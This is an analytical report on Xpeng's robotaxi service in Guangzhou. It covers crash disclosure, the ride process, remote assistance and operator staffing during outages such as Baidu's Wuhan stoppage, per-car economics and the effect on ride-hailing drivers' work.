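### Chinese operators and Xpeng's robotaxi

No comparable public record seems to exist for a Chinese operator. Baidu's Apollo Go, one of the country's largest services, made news this year for a breakdown in which its cars stalled. A stalled car can be dangerous even if it doesn't appear in a crash count. 新闻眼's *萝卜快跑"趴窝"三个月后，小鹏、吉利为何加速入场？* (2026) looks at why Xpeng and Geely pressed ahead three months later.

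To calculate a crash rate for Apollo Go, outsiders would need its driverless distance and a list of its crashes that defines what counts as one. American companies have to report their crashes, and Waymo voluntarily discloses its distance. According to IIHS, other companies in the United States don't disclose theirs, so their crash rates can't be calculated. Some Chinese districts also require crash reports, but the public can't use them unless the government releases them.

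News reports on Xpeng's robotaxi mention no crash or fault. This is mildly reassuring at best, because a car as safe as an average American driver would be expected to have only about 0.06 police-reportable crashes in 22,000 kilometres. An AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an international economic organisation, classified the car as a "hazard" in May because it might cause harm in future but had caused none so far, according to OECD's *Xpeng Begins Mass Production of AI-Powered Robotaxis in China*. The label is not a safety assessment, since software generated it from news articles about the start of production, before the first employee had ordered a ride.

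Crashes of private Xpeng cars using driver assistance belong in a separate record, because either the driver or the software may have made the mistake. Motorhead counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments under Tesla's driver assistance between January and September, compared with 24 driverless robotaxi crashes, so a combined record would mostly reflect crashes of cars with drivers. A crash in a private Xpeng could still reveal a weakness in the driving model it shares with the robotaxi, and the company should then test the robotaxi for that weakness.

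### What Xpeng would need to publish

An outsider could judge the decision to empty the driver's seat if Xpeng released the following, updated every month or quarter:

- The distance driven under automation, divided by software version, type of road and time of day, with separate totals for an officer at the wheel, an officer elsewhere in the car and no employee aboard.
- Every crash, including minor contact, with its speed, any injury or airbag deployment, and whether the software, an officer or a remote operator was in control.
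- Every intervention and its reason, the instructions to officers, and the number of cases in which a reconstruction ended in a crash.
- Dangerous events without contact, such as running a red light, entering closed roadworks or stopping in a live lane.
- The results of closed-track and fault tests, including the failures, and a check of the simulator against real near misses.
- A crash rate for human drivers on the same Guangzhou roads, with the definition of a crash and the method of adjustment.
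- A summary of the safety case and the name of the outside body that reviewed it.

Xpeng should also publish the limits it set before the tests began, including the result that would make it put a safety officer back behind the wheel. If it chooses the limits afterwards, it can call almost any safety record good enough.

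## Running the rides and helping the car from a distance

Besides driving, a taxi driver finds the passenger, helps with a suitcase and works out what to do when police have closed the road. With nobody at the wheel, Xpeng has to divide these tasks among the car, the booking app and staff who may be many kilometres away.

### One ride, from order to payment

He Xiaopeng took the first ride of the employee tests on 9 July and posted a video of it. *Xpeng's First Robotaxi Ride in Closed Beta* (2026) is a machine-made transcript of the conversation in the car, and Alvarez (2026) describes what the video shows in *XPeng CEO He Xiaopeng takes first internal Robotaxi test ride*. Together with the October reports on the app, these sources give a fairly complete account of a trip.

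1. The passenger opens Xpeng's mini-program, a small app that runs inside a larger one such as WeChat. Outsiders first have to unlock it with an invitation code.
2. While the car is on its way, the passenger can set the cabin temperature, which is 23 degrees by default, and choose a fragrance or a style of music.
3. The car stops at the pick-up point. For He this was the entrance to Xpeng's headquarters.
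4. The passenger gets in, fastens the seat belt and slides a control on the ceiling-mounted screen to set off.
5. During the trip, a golden line and circle on the screen indicate that the car is driving itself. The passenger can change the destination or add a stop.
6. On arrival, the screen warns the passenger to check the right rear side, and a tap on a button opens the door. If a sensor in the boot detects luggage, the car waits until the passenger has taken it out.
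7. The passenger pays, which in the employee tests meant a token 1 yuan. The car then logs the passenger out of any music or video account.

The invitation code limits who can order a car, but neither account of He's ride mentions a check on who gets in. Outside a busy station, a stranger could easily get into a car someone else ordered. The video's host hoped that passengers could one day describe their clothes, such as a yellow jacket, and have the car look for them. Alvarez lists this as a future feature.

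Choosing a pick-up point is harder than the video makes it look. The host recalled a robotaxi in Silicon Valley that waited in a car park 100 metres away, and three people had to run to reach it before it left, whereas a human driver would have phoned them. He Xiaopeng said that other companies put a lot of labour into pick-up and drop-off points, while Xpeng lets its model choose them instead of writing more and more rules. That should make it easier to open a new district, but the model could also choose a cycle lane or the wrong side of a six-lane road. The share of passengers who give up before finding their car would be a good measure of how well it chooses.

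He also pointed out that old people and children may need help with the door or the seat belt.

### What riders have reported

He gave his ride ten out of ten. He said the car had got past two illegally parked cars and through roadworks on a two-lane road, and that the safety officer in front had not moved throughout. These details are useful, but the trip began at Xpeng's front door and He mentioned that the road had been under construction all along, so the engineers had probably driven it many times.

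Later accounts are shorter and just as favourable. In the September video *传说中3000TOPS算力的小鹏Robotaxi在窄路表现如何？*, 试驾小分队 (2026) reports that the robotaxi smoothly avoided an electric bike that appeared suddenly on a narrow road. For its Tech Day in November, Xpeng invited three people who had crossed Canada using Tesla's driver assistance. They found the whole robotaxi ride reassuring and comfortable, according to 人间百味集 (2026) in *2026小鹏科技日海外媒体体验RoboTaxi*. Neither caption gives the length of the ride or describes who sat in front, and the September one includes Xpeng's slogan for its driving model as a hashtag.

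None of these riders mentions a hesitation, a detour or an intervention. The more than 2,200 employee rides very likely included at least one, so the accounts probably reflect who was invited and what they chose to post. A reporter with an ordinary code could learn more by ordering the same trip twenty times at different hours and noting every detour, unexplained stop and rejected order.

One article, *小鹏主驾无人的Robotaxi，普通用户现在能约到体验吗？* (洗车日, 2026), states that a safety officer still sits in the front passenger seat on rides with an empty driver's seat. According to a note at the end, software wrote the article from public information, and the article gives no source for this detail. The detail fits Xpeng's target of removing the officer in 2027, but it is only a lead to follow up.

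### From employees to the public

In July, when only employees could ride, Xpeng aimed to admit outside users in the second half of the year, according to Alvarez. It did so in October with the invitation codes, and it has promised to open the service to the public in December. *XPENG names Robotaxi service 'XPENG YOYO'* (Monika, 2026) reports that Xpeng wanted to gain operating experience from the invited riders before the demonstration stage.

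Each group of riders tests something different. Employees know the car and will probably forgive a long wait. People who apply for a code are curious about the technology and have read how it works. The public includes passengers who are drunk, in labour or unable to read the screen, and some who will get out and leave the door open. The screen reminds riders to shut the door, but if one doesn't and the car can't close it, a remote operator can do little except phone the passenger or send somebody.

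Xpeng was still refining how it handles such problems in late October, 凤凰网科技 reported, about two months before the planned public opening.

### What a remote operator does

The robotaxi stops and sends a request for help when its software finds no path it is allowed to take, for example when a lorry has broken down and a police officer is waving traffic across a solid white line. Other common reasons for a request are a fault in the car, a collision or a passenger pressing a help button.

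The operator needs live video from the cameras, along with the car's position, speed and planned path. Xpeng hasn't published what its cars send, but video uses most of the bandwidth in any such system. A car with seven cameras, like Xpeng's research cars, would send 28 megabits per second if each camera needed four. Ten of these cars at the same blocked junction would send 280 megabits per second over the same part of the mobile network.

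The operator can help in two ways. With remote advice, the operator confirms that the car may cross the line, or draws a path on the screen. The car still steers itself and can brake for a cyclist the operator has overlooked. With remote driving, the operator steers and brakes, and the car carries out each command.

Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. If the picture is 0.2 seconds old, the operator takes 1 second to react and the command takes another 0.1 seconds to arrive, a car going 50 km/h travels 18 metres before it responds. At 5 km/h it travels 1.8 metres, so remote driving is best kept to walking pace. A company may still want remote driving for when the car's software has failed and can't follow advice. But remote operators can also make mistakes, as in the five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which one was steering.

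### What Xpeng has disclosed about its platform

The platform that Xpeng finished in August is for what He Xiaopeng calls "cloud takeover" (云端接管), according to 乐天 (2026), in *何小鹏：小鹏Robotaxi完成超2千次内测订单 明年无安全员载客运营*. Chinese carmakers use 接管, "takeover", for when a driver takes back the wheel, so the word suggests that Xpeng's operators can drive the car, though the company may also use it for giving the car advice. Gasgoo translates it more loosely as "intervention".

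Xpeng hasn't disclosed how many operators it employs, how many cars each one watches, how long a request takes to reach them or whether the cars have a second mobile connection. It also hasn't described a help button for passengers. Pony.ai's newest robotaxi, which also runs in Guangzhou, has a physical SOS button that calls remote staff to help free the car, according to 环球网.

In the July video, He argued that his car needs less of this help. He said that when robotaxis got stuck on his trips in Silicon Valley, remote staff usually resolved the problem, especially with Waymo's previous generation, while Xpeng's car could complete its trips by itself. He was comparing his memories of an older system with one successful ride. Counting remote requests per thousand kilometres would test the claim, and Xpeng should already have that figure from the cars it runs under the August permit.

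### When a remote officer may replace one in the car

China's transport ministry set national terms for staffing self-driving taxis in its December 2023 trial guidance on self-driving transport services. Taxis with conditional or high automation (Levels 3 and 4) must carry a driver or safety officer. A "fully automated" taxi may use a remote safety officer instead if the city government agrees and the car stays within a designated area. There must be at least one remote officer for every three cars.

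Read literally, this doesn't help Xpeng, because "fully automated" means Level 5 in China's national standard and Xpeng describes its robotaxi as Level 4. Yet several Chinese cities have let Level 4 taxis carry passengers with no employee aboard, probably by treating the services as tests or demonstrations under city rules. Guangzhou could do the same for Xpeng. The guidance is also three years old, so the ministry or the city may since have set a different ratio. The ratio that applies to Xpeng should be in its permit.

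An officer was in the car on He Xiaopeng's July ride because Xpeng still has to show that it can manage without one, including that enough people are watching remotely. He Xiaopeng instead blamed regulation, saying that the rules require a phase of manned tests first.

### How many operators 100 cars need

The following example is illustrative, since Xpeng has published no figures of this kind. Suppose that each of 100 cars needs two minutes of help every two hours. The average number of busy operators is then

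100 × 2 / 120 ≈ 1.7.

Two operators could just about do the work, but requests don't arrive at even intervals. The table is based on requests that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, two minutes on average. The last column shows how long it would take to help all 100 cars if they sent their requests at once and each needed exactly two minutes.

| Operators on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait | Time to clear 100 simultaneous requests |
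|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 4.5 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 3 | 30% | 27 seconds | 68 minutes |
| 5 | 3% | 1 second | 40 minutes |
| 34 (one for every three cars) | Almost none | Almost none | 6 minutes |

On an ordinary day, five operators would be plenty for 100 cars, and the 34 under the ministry's ratio would be idle nearly all the time. A company therefore has a strong reason to ask for a looser ratio. But the last column shows the reason for caution, which is that one cause can stop many cars at once, and a team sized for the average day then leaves most passengers waiting.

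A network failure is worse than the table shows. The operators can't see the cameras' pictures or send commands, so having 34 operators instead of five doesn't help. Passengers phone for help, and the company has to send people to the cars. If ten crews each needed half an hour per car, they would take five hours to move 100 cars.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Some of Waymo's cars stopped at the dark junctions and stayed there, blocking traffic that was already slow. Waymo suspended its service that evening and restarted it the next day.

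An industry insider quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) attributes the stops to a "minimal risk" strategy, in which a car halts if it can't continue safely. Waymo said its software treated dark signals as four-way stops, where cars take turns, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But it said the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and the power cut produced so many requests that the staff fell behind and the cars had to wait.

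This closely matches the last column of the table. Each request was sensible by itself, and an operator could have answered it in moments. Waymo's remedy was to reduce the number of requests by giving the cars information about power cuts, so that they needed less confirmation to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures. Hiring more operators would have helped less, because a larger power cut or a larger fleet would have caused another backlog.

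### Wuhan, March 2026

China's largest known robotaxi stoppage began in Wuhan at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Baidu's Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city. A traffic police officer said at least 100 of them had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

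The Baidu cars stopped without pulling over, and some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) describes videos of other vehicles rear-ending stationary robotaxis.

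Passengers had very different experiences. One told reporters that the ride had been jerky from the start and that the car had stopped suddenly after a turn. A message on the screen said to stay belted in and that help would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button and reached an agent within seconds. The agent blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The door opened normally, and the passenger walked away.

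A man named Lu spent nearly two hours in the car on the Third Ring Road, where lorries sped past and walking away was much more dangerous. The system repeatedly cut off his calls from the rear-seat screen, and he finally got through on an ordinary phone line, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. An overloaded call centre would explain why one passenger reached an agent in seconds and another couldn't, but Baidu hasn't confirmed this.

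The cause is also uncertain. Police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure". 数智研究社 (2026) states in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk stop. This matches what the agent told the passenger. The city's transport bureau promised in April that the findings would be made public, but FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not published the cause or its corrections by September. It is unclear why most of the fleet apparently kept working.

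If the cars had only lost their connection, they could still sense their surroundings, steer and brake, so the engineers who designed the response chose to have them stop where they were. A stationary car in the middle lane of a ring road is in more danger than one that drives on for another minute and stops at the side. The argument for stopping immediately is that a car without a connection has no remote safety officer and perhaps no permission to carry on.

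China's new national safety standard reflects this view. 数智研究社 reports that the final draft, completed in June, requires the system in the car to handle the situation by itself when the connection is unstable or remote help fails. If the final standard keeps this wording, a maker can't count the remote operator as the car's backup.

Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the day after the stoppage. In August, riders could again order cars in some outer districts, but riders in one of those districts found none available. Eight months after the stoppage, city officials said that Apollo Go was road-testing in one district to prepare for a staged return to commercial trials, according to *百度萝卜快跑Q3财报* (潮涌AI, 2026).

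Other companies were affected too, because authorities stopped issuing new licences for self-driving vehicles nationwide, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. Xpeng received its remote-testing permit in August, so the pause had either ended by then or didn't cover that kind of permit.

### Cutting the connection on purpose

Xpeng's service is much smaller than Baidu's was in Wuhan, so a stoppage today would affect few people, which makes this a good time to test for one. With a safety officer in each car, Xpeng could cut the mobile connection of ten robotaxis at once, first on a closed site and then on quiet streets at night. The test should include a car in a middle lane, one in a tunnel and one that a remote operator is halfway through steering around an obstacle.

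The useful results would be where each car stopped, how long it took to get there and how soon a crew reached it. Somebody should also sit in the back of each car and try to call for help using only the buttons and phone numbers an ordinary passenger would find.

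## What the rides cost and what they mean for drivers' work

He Xiaopeng expects a robotaxi in Guangzhou to cover its costs in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. He gave the forecast to the Wall Street Journal in July 2026, as 凤凰网科技 reported, and 快科技 repeated it in October. Neither report lists the costs he had in mind.

### What "break-even" covers

Robotaxi companies say that a car breaks even when its fares cover the cost of running it. Pony.ai's finance chief, Wang Haojun, includes seven costs, according to 每经网: depreciation (the value the car loses as it wears out), electricity, pay for remote and ground staff, cleaning and repairs, insurance, parking, and mobile data. Depreciation makes up about half of the total. Xpeng may well count similar costs.

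潮涌AI (2026) points out in *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* that the break-even calculation for each car leaves out research, head office and the cost of launching in a new city. A company can therefore break even on every car and still lose a lot of money.

He's forecast depends on Xpeng having enough cars within each operating zone, according to Internet Info Agency. When cars are close together, each one drives a shorter distance to its next passenger, and one cleaning crew can look after more of them. He thinks a few hundred cars would be enough in a small city. Reuters' *China's Xpeng begins mass production of robotaxis in Guangzhou* said in May that the company would probably build hundreds to thousands of robotaxis over the following 12 to 18 months. A few hundred would not be enough if Xpeng had to divide them between Guangzhou and several partners.

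The date also looks ambitious. Pony.ai launched its Guangzhou service in 2018 and didn't break even per car there until November 2025. Xpeng hopes to do so about a year after opening to the public. It is starting with a mass-produced car, which Pony.ai did not have in 2018, but it has to remove the safety officer first. Its target for that is sometime in 2027, with no more specific date.

### The price of the car

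In November 2025, Ticong reported that each of Xpeng's three planned robotaxi models would cost under 200,000 yuan, or about $28,000. This was an estimate for cars not yet in production, and Xpeng does not seem to have given a newer figure for the GX robotaxi.

Xpeng's estimate of 200,000 yuan seems optimistic, because Pony.ai, which has more than 2,700 robotaxis on the road, is still working towards a higher figure. Pony.ai wants to bring the cost of the whole car, including the battery and self-driving equipment, below 230,000 yuan, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Auto China 2026*. Wang told 每经网 in August that the 2027 version would cost tens of thousands of yuan less to build than this year's.

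Leaving out lidar should keep Xpeng's costs down, but the GX is large and has many backup parts. A partner buying one would pay Xpeng's profit margin as well as the cost of building it.

### One car, one day

Xpeng has not published enough figures for a proper account, so the estimate below combines official figures from Guangzhou and other Chinese cities with assumptions.

WeRide's robotaxis in China averaged 21 orders a day in the third quarter of 2026, 每经网 reports. In Ningbo, a port city south of Shanghai, an average ride-hailing order brought in 20 yuan in the first half of 2026, according to 范 and 金 (2026) in *在宁波跑网约车月入多少？官方数据来了*. At that fare, a robotaxi would bring in 420 yuan a day, close to the 428 yuan a day that a busy ride-hailing car in Guangzhou brought in in late 2025, as 蒋 and 黎 (2026) report in *市场占比跌破两成，广州传统出租车承压转型之路在何方*.

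Depreciation depends on how far the car drives before it is scrapped. An ordinary Guangzhou taxi covers 280 kilometres a day. In neighbouring Dongguan, a ride-hailing car has to be scrapped at 600,000 kilometres, according to *运力已趋于饱和！东莞发布上半年出租汽车市场运行监测信息* (莫, 2026). At 280 kilometres a day, a robotaxi would reach that limit in a little under six years.

| Item | Yuan per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
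| Fares | +420 | 21 trips at 20 yuan |
| Booking platform's fee | −42 | Assumption: 10 percent |
| Depreciation | −93 | The 2025 estimate of 200,000 yuan, over 600,000 km |
| Electricity | −60 | Assumption: Ningbo's electric ride-hailing cars use 43 yuan's worth, but the GX is large |
| Insurance | −30 | Assumption |
| Cleaning, repairs, ground crew, parking and data | −80 | Assumption |
| Left to pay safety officers | 115 | |

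The car therefore earns 115 yuan a day, not counting the pay of anyone who watches it. Assume that it runs for 16 hours a day and that a safety officer costs the employer 40 yuan an hour.

| Where the officer works | Officer's cost per car | Result per day |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | 640 yuan | −525 yuan |
| Front passenger seat | 640 yuan | −525 yuan |
| Remote desk, watching 3 cars | 213 yuan | −98 yuan |
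| Remote desk, watching 10 cars | 64 yuan | +51 yuan |

Moving the officer from the driver's seat to the passenger seat saves no money, and it may cost more if someone also has to watch the car remotely. The November rides were a technical step for Xpeng, but they did not lower its costs if an employee was sitting in front.

Taking the officer out of the car saves most of the money, but Xpeng would still fall slightly short of breaking even at the transport ministry's ratio of one remote officer for every three cars. On these figures, it would need at least six cars per officer.

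Robotaxis also have to compete with human drivers who work for less than the assumed cost of a safety officer. Liu, a Guangzhou taxi driver whom 蒋 and 黎 interviewed, works about 14 hours a day and takes in just over 500 yuan. After paying 6,550 yuan a month to rent his taxi, he has about 300 yuan a day left before paying for electricity, or little more than 20 yuan an hour.

### How easily the result changes

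The profit of 51 yuan in the last row is thin, and any of several ordinary changes would wipe it out.

| Change, with one officer for 10 cars | Result per day |
|---|---|
| None | +51 yuan |
| Car costs 300,000 yuan | +4 yuan |
| Platform takes 22 percent | 0 |
| Each trip brings in 14.7 yuan | −50 yuan |
| 15 trips a day | −57 yuan |

Xpeng can avoid the platform's 22 percent fee when riders book through its own app, but it also plans to take bookings through Amap, a popular map app. That fee is at the lower end of what reporters found platforms taking from human drivers' ordinary fares, according to 瞰见Lab's *无人驾驶网约车终于能自己赚钱了，可困在方向盘后的几百万失业中年人怎么办？* (2026).

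瞰见Lab reports that Pony.ai's newest robotaxis in Shenzhen averaged 23 orders and 338 yuan a day, or about 14.7 yuan per order. The Chinese term used for the 338 yuan, 净收入, most likely means revenue after discounts. Ordinary taxis in Guangzhou take in almost twice as much per trip, about 27.6 yuan, so Pony.ai's passengers are either taking shorter rides or paying lower fares.

Pony.ai says it breaks even in Shenzhen, so its costs there can't be much above 338 yuan per car a day. If depreciation is half of that, about 169 yuan is left for everything else. The estimate above puts the same items at 234 yuan, including the remote officer but not the platform's fee. Its assumptions may therefore be too pessimistic for an experienced operator, though Xpeng is not one yet.

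The number of trips matters most, so He's condition about density is reasonable. That number is also the hardest factor to control. Pony.ai has joined its two service areas in Guangzhou into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres, according to its quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), published under its Chinese name, 小马智行. Xpeng will be looking for passengers in the same area.

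To show that it had reached break-even, Xpeng would have to publish its trips per car, the average fare after discounts, the price of the car, the number of cars per officer and the costs it counted. It should also give the result for a whole fleet over at least a quarter, because a good week in one busy district would prove very little.

### Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu

Pony.ai reached per-car break-even in Guangzhou in November 2025 and in Shenzhen in February 2026. WeRide announced in November 2026 that its Guangzhou fleet, which serves central Huangpu and all of the Tianhe and Haizhu districts, had done the same. These are the companies' own figures. According to 魏 and 鲁 (2026), in *单车盈利后 智驾双雄走上双岔路*, industry analyst Zhang Xinyuan considers Pony.ai's result more solid because it has held up for longer and in two cities, and regards WeRide's as a short-term result from a single place.

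Baidu is harder to compare because the figures 潮涌AI reports for it measure growth and don't show whether a car earns back its cost. Its Apollo Go service was in 30 cities by October, and its orders for fully driverless rides in Shenzhen grew by about 170 percent in the third quarter.

Break-even per car has not made either Pony.ai or WeRide profitable.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Pony.ai | WeRide |
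|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 299 million yuan | 322 million yuan |
| Revenue from robotaxis | 119 million yuan | Over 100 million yuan |
| Research spending | 403 million yuan | 465 million yuan |
| Operating loss | 461 million yuan | 333 million yuan |

Each company spent more on research than it earned in total revenue. WeRide earned over 90 percent of its robotaxi revenue abroad, so its newly profitable Guangzhou cars contribute very little to the total. WeRide expects its first quarter of positive cash flow in 2028.

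Pony.ai says it needs 40,000 to 50,000 robotaxis in China's larger cities before its cash flow turns positive. It had 2,768 worldwide at the end of September, so the fleet would have to grow at least fourteenfold. The estimate is consistent with He's claim that a few hundred cars are enough in a small city, because He was referring to revenue that covers only the cars' own costs, and Pony.ai also includes the cost of its engineers.

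Xpeng has an advantage because its research spending, which Gasgoo put at 2.91 billion yuan in the second quarter, also goes into the cars it sells to private buyers. Robotaxi revenue doesn't have to cover all of that spending. It could hardly do so anyway, since a thousand cars each earning 51 yuan a day would bring in less than 19 million yuan a year. Whether the robotaxi business is worth having depends more on what Xpeng earns from its partners.

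Insuring a Pony.ai robotaxi now costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025. Insurers lose money if they underestimate crashes, so the fall suggests that claims have been low, which is encouraging for the whole industry. Xpeng has a much shorter record to show insurers, so it may have to pay more at first.

### How many drivers there are and what they earn

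China had issued about 7.48 million ride-hailing licences by October 2024, but many of the holders rarely drive or have stopped, so the active workforce is smaller. 瞰见Lab reports that about 390,400 people in Guangzhou had a licence at the end of June 2026, and about 108,300 drivers were online there on an average day.

The city also had 25,512 drivers of ordinary taxis at the end of 2025, down from 37,545 in 2021. Their cars' average takings fell by 24 percent in the same period, from 758 to 575 yuan a day. Takings rose slightly, from 419 to 428 yuan, for ride-hailing cars with at least ten orders a day, but only about 60,000 of the city's nearly 218,000 licensed ride-hailing cars were that busy.

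Drivers keep only part of the fares they collect. Ningbo publishes figures for a busy electric ride-hailing car, which brings in 9,110 yuan a month in fares. After paying 3,100 yuan for the lease and 1,290 for charging, the driver has 4,720 yuan left, before counting the platform's commission and any bonuses. Guangzhou's drivers probably take in more, but they have the same kinds of expenses.

瞰见Lab cites a survey of more than 5,400 ride-hailing drivers in 13 provinces, which found that 77 percent had taken up the work after becoming unemployed. Their average age was almost 40, and 63 percent were the only person in their family with work.

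### The argument that robotaxis displace drivers

瞰见Lab argues that replacing drivers starts to make financial sense once each car breaks even. When a company stops losing money on each robotaxi, it has a reason to expand its fleet until it runs out of passengers or permits. The article is an opinion piece and includes no interviews with drivers or companies, but its reasoning is sound, and Pony.ai's plan to have 3,500 cars by the end of December is consistent with it.

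Passengers seem willing to switch from ordinary ride-hailing to robotaxis. BCG, a consultancy, found that more than half of robotaxi users in China had a stronger preference for driverless rides after their first one. Many of their complaints about ordinary ride-hailing were about the drivers. People who choose to try a robotaxi are probably keener on the idea than most, so the result may not hold for everyone.

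Guangzhou's taxi trade shows how quickly a cheaper, more convenient service can draw passengers away from an older one. Taxis carried 52 percent of the city's taxi and ride-hailing passengers in 2019 and 18 percent in 2025. 范伟贤, the secretary-general of Guangdong's public transport association, attributes the decline mainly to ride-hailing, but also to the growing metro and the spread of electric bikes. Over 12,000 taxi drivers have left the trade since 2021. Some of them became ride-hailing drivers, but drivers who lose work to robotaxis can't switch to driving robotaxis.

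An average ride-hailing car in Guangzhou completes 13.4 orders a day and a robotaxi about 21, so one robotaxi can do the work of roughly 1.6 ride-hailing cars. If all 10,000 self-driving vehicles in the city's draft target for 2027 were robotaxis, they could take over the orders of about 15,700 cars, equivalent to 14 percent of the drivers online on an average day. The real share would be lower because the target includes other vehicles and some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken the metro or not travelled.

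### The argument that fleets are too small to matter yet

China's ride-hailing companies handled 981 million orders in September 2026, according to 光明网's *网约车监管信息交互系统9月份共收到订单信息9.81亿单* (2026). If all the robotaxis Pony.ai and WeRide own worldwide had worked in China at 21 orders a day, they would have added about 3.2 million orders that month, or a third of one percent of the total. Adding Baidu's fleet would raise the share, but probably not above one percent. Even the 50,000 cars Pony.ai hopes for would handle only about 3 percent of national orders, though drivers in the biggest cities would notice them much sooner than drivers elsewhere.

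Drivers' incomes are also falling in places with few robotaxis or none. Dongguan has no citywide commercial robotaxi service, yet its busy ride-hailing cars took in only 293 yuan a day in the first half of 2026. In Huizhou, another city in the same province, more than half of the cars got fewer than ten orders a day. Officials there blamed too many cars and drivers, according to *订单锐减、运力过剩！惠州网约车过半日均接单不足10单* (田, 2026).

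The closest thing to a natural experiment is in Wuhan, where Baidu had more than 1,000 robotaxis until it suspended the service on 1 April. If they had been the main reason for drivers' low takings, takings should have risen somewhat in April and May. 瞰见Lab reports that daily takings per car declined over the first five months of the year. This suggests that oversupply is the larger problem, though it is far from proof, since demand changes with the season and new drivers may have joined.

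People also keep entering ride-hailing work in Guangzhou, which issued about 21,000 new ride-hailing licences in the first half of 2026 while its robotaxi fleets were expanding. These newcomers probably put more pressure on existing drivers than the robotaxis did. A thousand robotaxis would take about as many orders as 1,600 ordinary cars.

None of this reporting measures jobs lost to robotaxis. The fleets are so small that they probably haven't caused much unemployment so far, but their current size doesn't show whether that will still be true in five years. Xpeng's service is too small to have had any effect. It provided 2,200 employee rides in three months, while ride-hailing cars in Guangzhou carry 2.67 million passengers a day. An Xpeng robotaxi with a safety officer aboard also needs as many people as a taxi does.

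### The jobs that remain

Somebody still has to clean the car, take it for repairs and deal with the aftermath of a crash. Wang told 每经网 in July that remote staff, ground crews and operations centres take over this work.

The Toyota robotaxis that Pony.ai put into public service in Guangzhou in November rely partly on Toyota's dealers for maintenance, charging and cleaning, according to 陈 (2026), in *小马智行与丰田量产Robotaxi广州接单 L4自动驾驶加速运营落地*. Xpeng's partners could make a similar arrangement, which would give work to mechanics and cleaners already employed at dealerships.

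There will be far fewer of these jobs than driving jobs. Pony.ai's technology chief, Lou Tiancheng, says that 100 robotaxis need only three people to run each day. 潮涌AI notes that the company has not said whether this includes remote assistance and engineering support. If the figure means three people on duty at any moment, covering those posts around the clock takes about 13 employees working 40 hours a week.

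Pony.ai's staffing figures lead to a similar estimate. The company had 481 people in operations at the end of 2025, or 17 for every 100 cars in its by then larger fleet of September 2026. The count may include people who work on its self-driving lorries, and it leaves out dealers and other contractors. But 100 robotaxis can handle as many orders as almost 160 average ride-hailing cars, so even twice as many jobs would replace only a small part of the drivers' work.

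The new jobs may also go to different people. 瞰见Lab writes that ride-hailing suits a 45-year-old who has just lost a factory job because it has no interview and, in practice, no upper age limit. A company hiring for a remote desk can pick from many applicants. Cleaning and charging jobs are easier to get, but neither Pony.ai nor Xpeng has published what those jobs pay.

### What officials have done

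Local governments have mostly warned people against becoming drivers. Guangzhou's transport department has said several times that the market is close to saturation and that newcomers should look carefully at the likely income. In September 2026, Dongguan also told people considering the trade to take the development of driverless cars into account, though the cars are still only being tested there.

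That advice is sensible for somebody who hasn't yet signed a lease but does little for a driver with two years left on a car loan. 瞰见Lab proposes that cities assess the effect on jobs and publish the results before they admit more robotaxis. It also proposes that operators help pay for retraining and give former drivers the first chance at remote and maintenance work. The reports on Guangzhou and Dongguan mention no such programme.

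Guangzhou already has much of the data it would need for an assessment. It publishes the average orders and takings of taxis and ride-hailing cars every six months. If it broke these figures down by district and added the number of robotaxi trips, researchers could compare drivers' takings in districts like Tianhe, where robotaxis are common, with those in similar ones the fleets have not reached.

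## Selling the robotaxi to operators in other countries

From 2027, Xpeng wants to sell its car and driving system to operators abroad and support them while they run the service. It does not plan to run taxi fleets there itself. In July, He Xiaopeng contrasted this approach with that of Waymo, which runs its own cars, 凤凰网科技 reported. The two approaches partly overlap in Austin and Atlanta, where passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber, which also looks after the fleet.

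### What Xpeng would supply and how it would earn money

On its 16 November results call, Xpeng said it would spend the coming months in Guangzhou refining a product and service that it can repeat elsewhere. In 2027 it would then offer partners worldwide a 整体解决方案, or "complete solution", according to 黄 (2026), in *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布*. That wording is a journalist's summary of the call. TechWeb reports another term from Tech Day, 可拎包部署, which plays on a phrase for furnished flats that a tenant can move into with just a suitcase.

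乐天 quotes He Xiaopeng as saying in August that Xpeng would earn money through vehicle sales, technical services and a share of operating revenue (整车销售、技术服务及运营分成). Xpeng has not published its prices or the size of its share.

Xpeng could earn more from a share of the fares than from selling the car. The example below uses the earlier estimate for a Guangzhou robotaxi, which costs 200,000 yuan, takes 420 yuan a day in fares and lasts 600,000 kilometres. It assumes that Xpeng takes 10 percent of fares and earns its usual margin on the car. That margin was 13.1 percent in the third quarter, according to 郭 (2026) in *何小鹏连定7大目标冲盈利！海外冲击10万年销，明年要靠卖技术赚钱*.

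| Xpeng's income from one car | Yuan over the car's life |
|---|---|
| Margin on the sale | 26,200 |
| 10 percent of fares | 90,000 |
| Technical services | Unknown |

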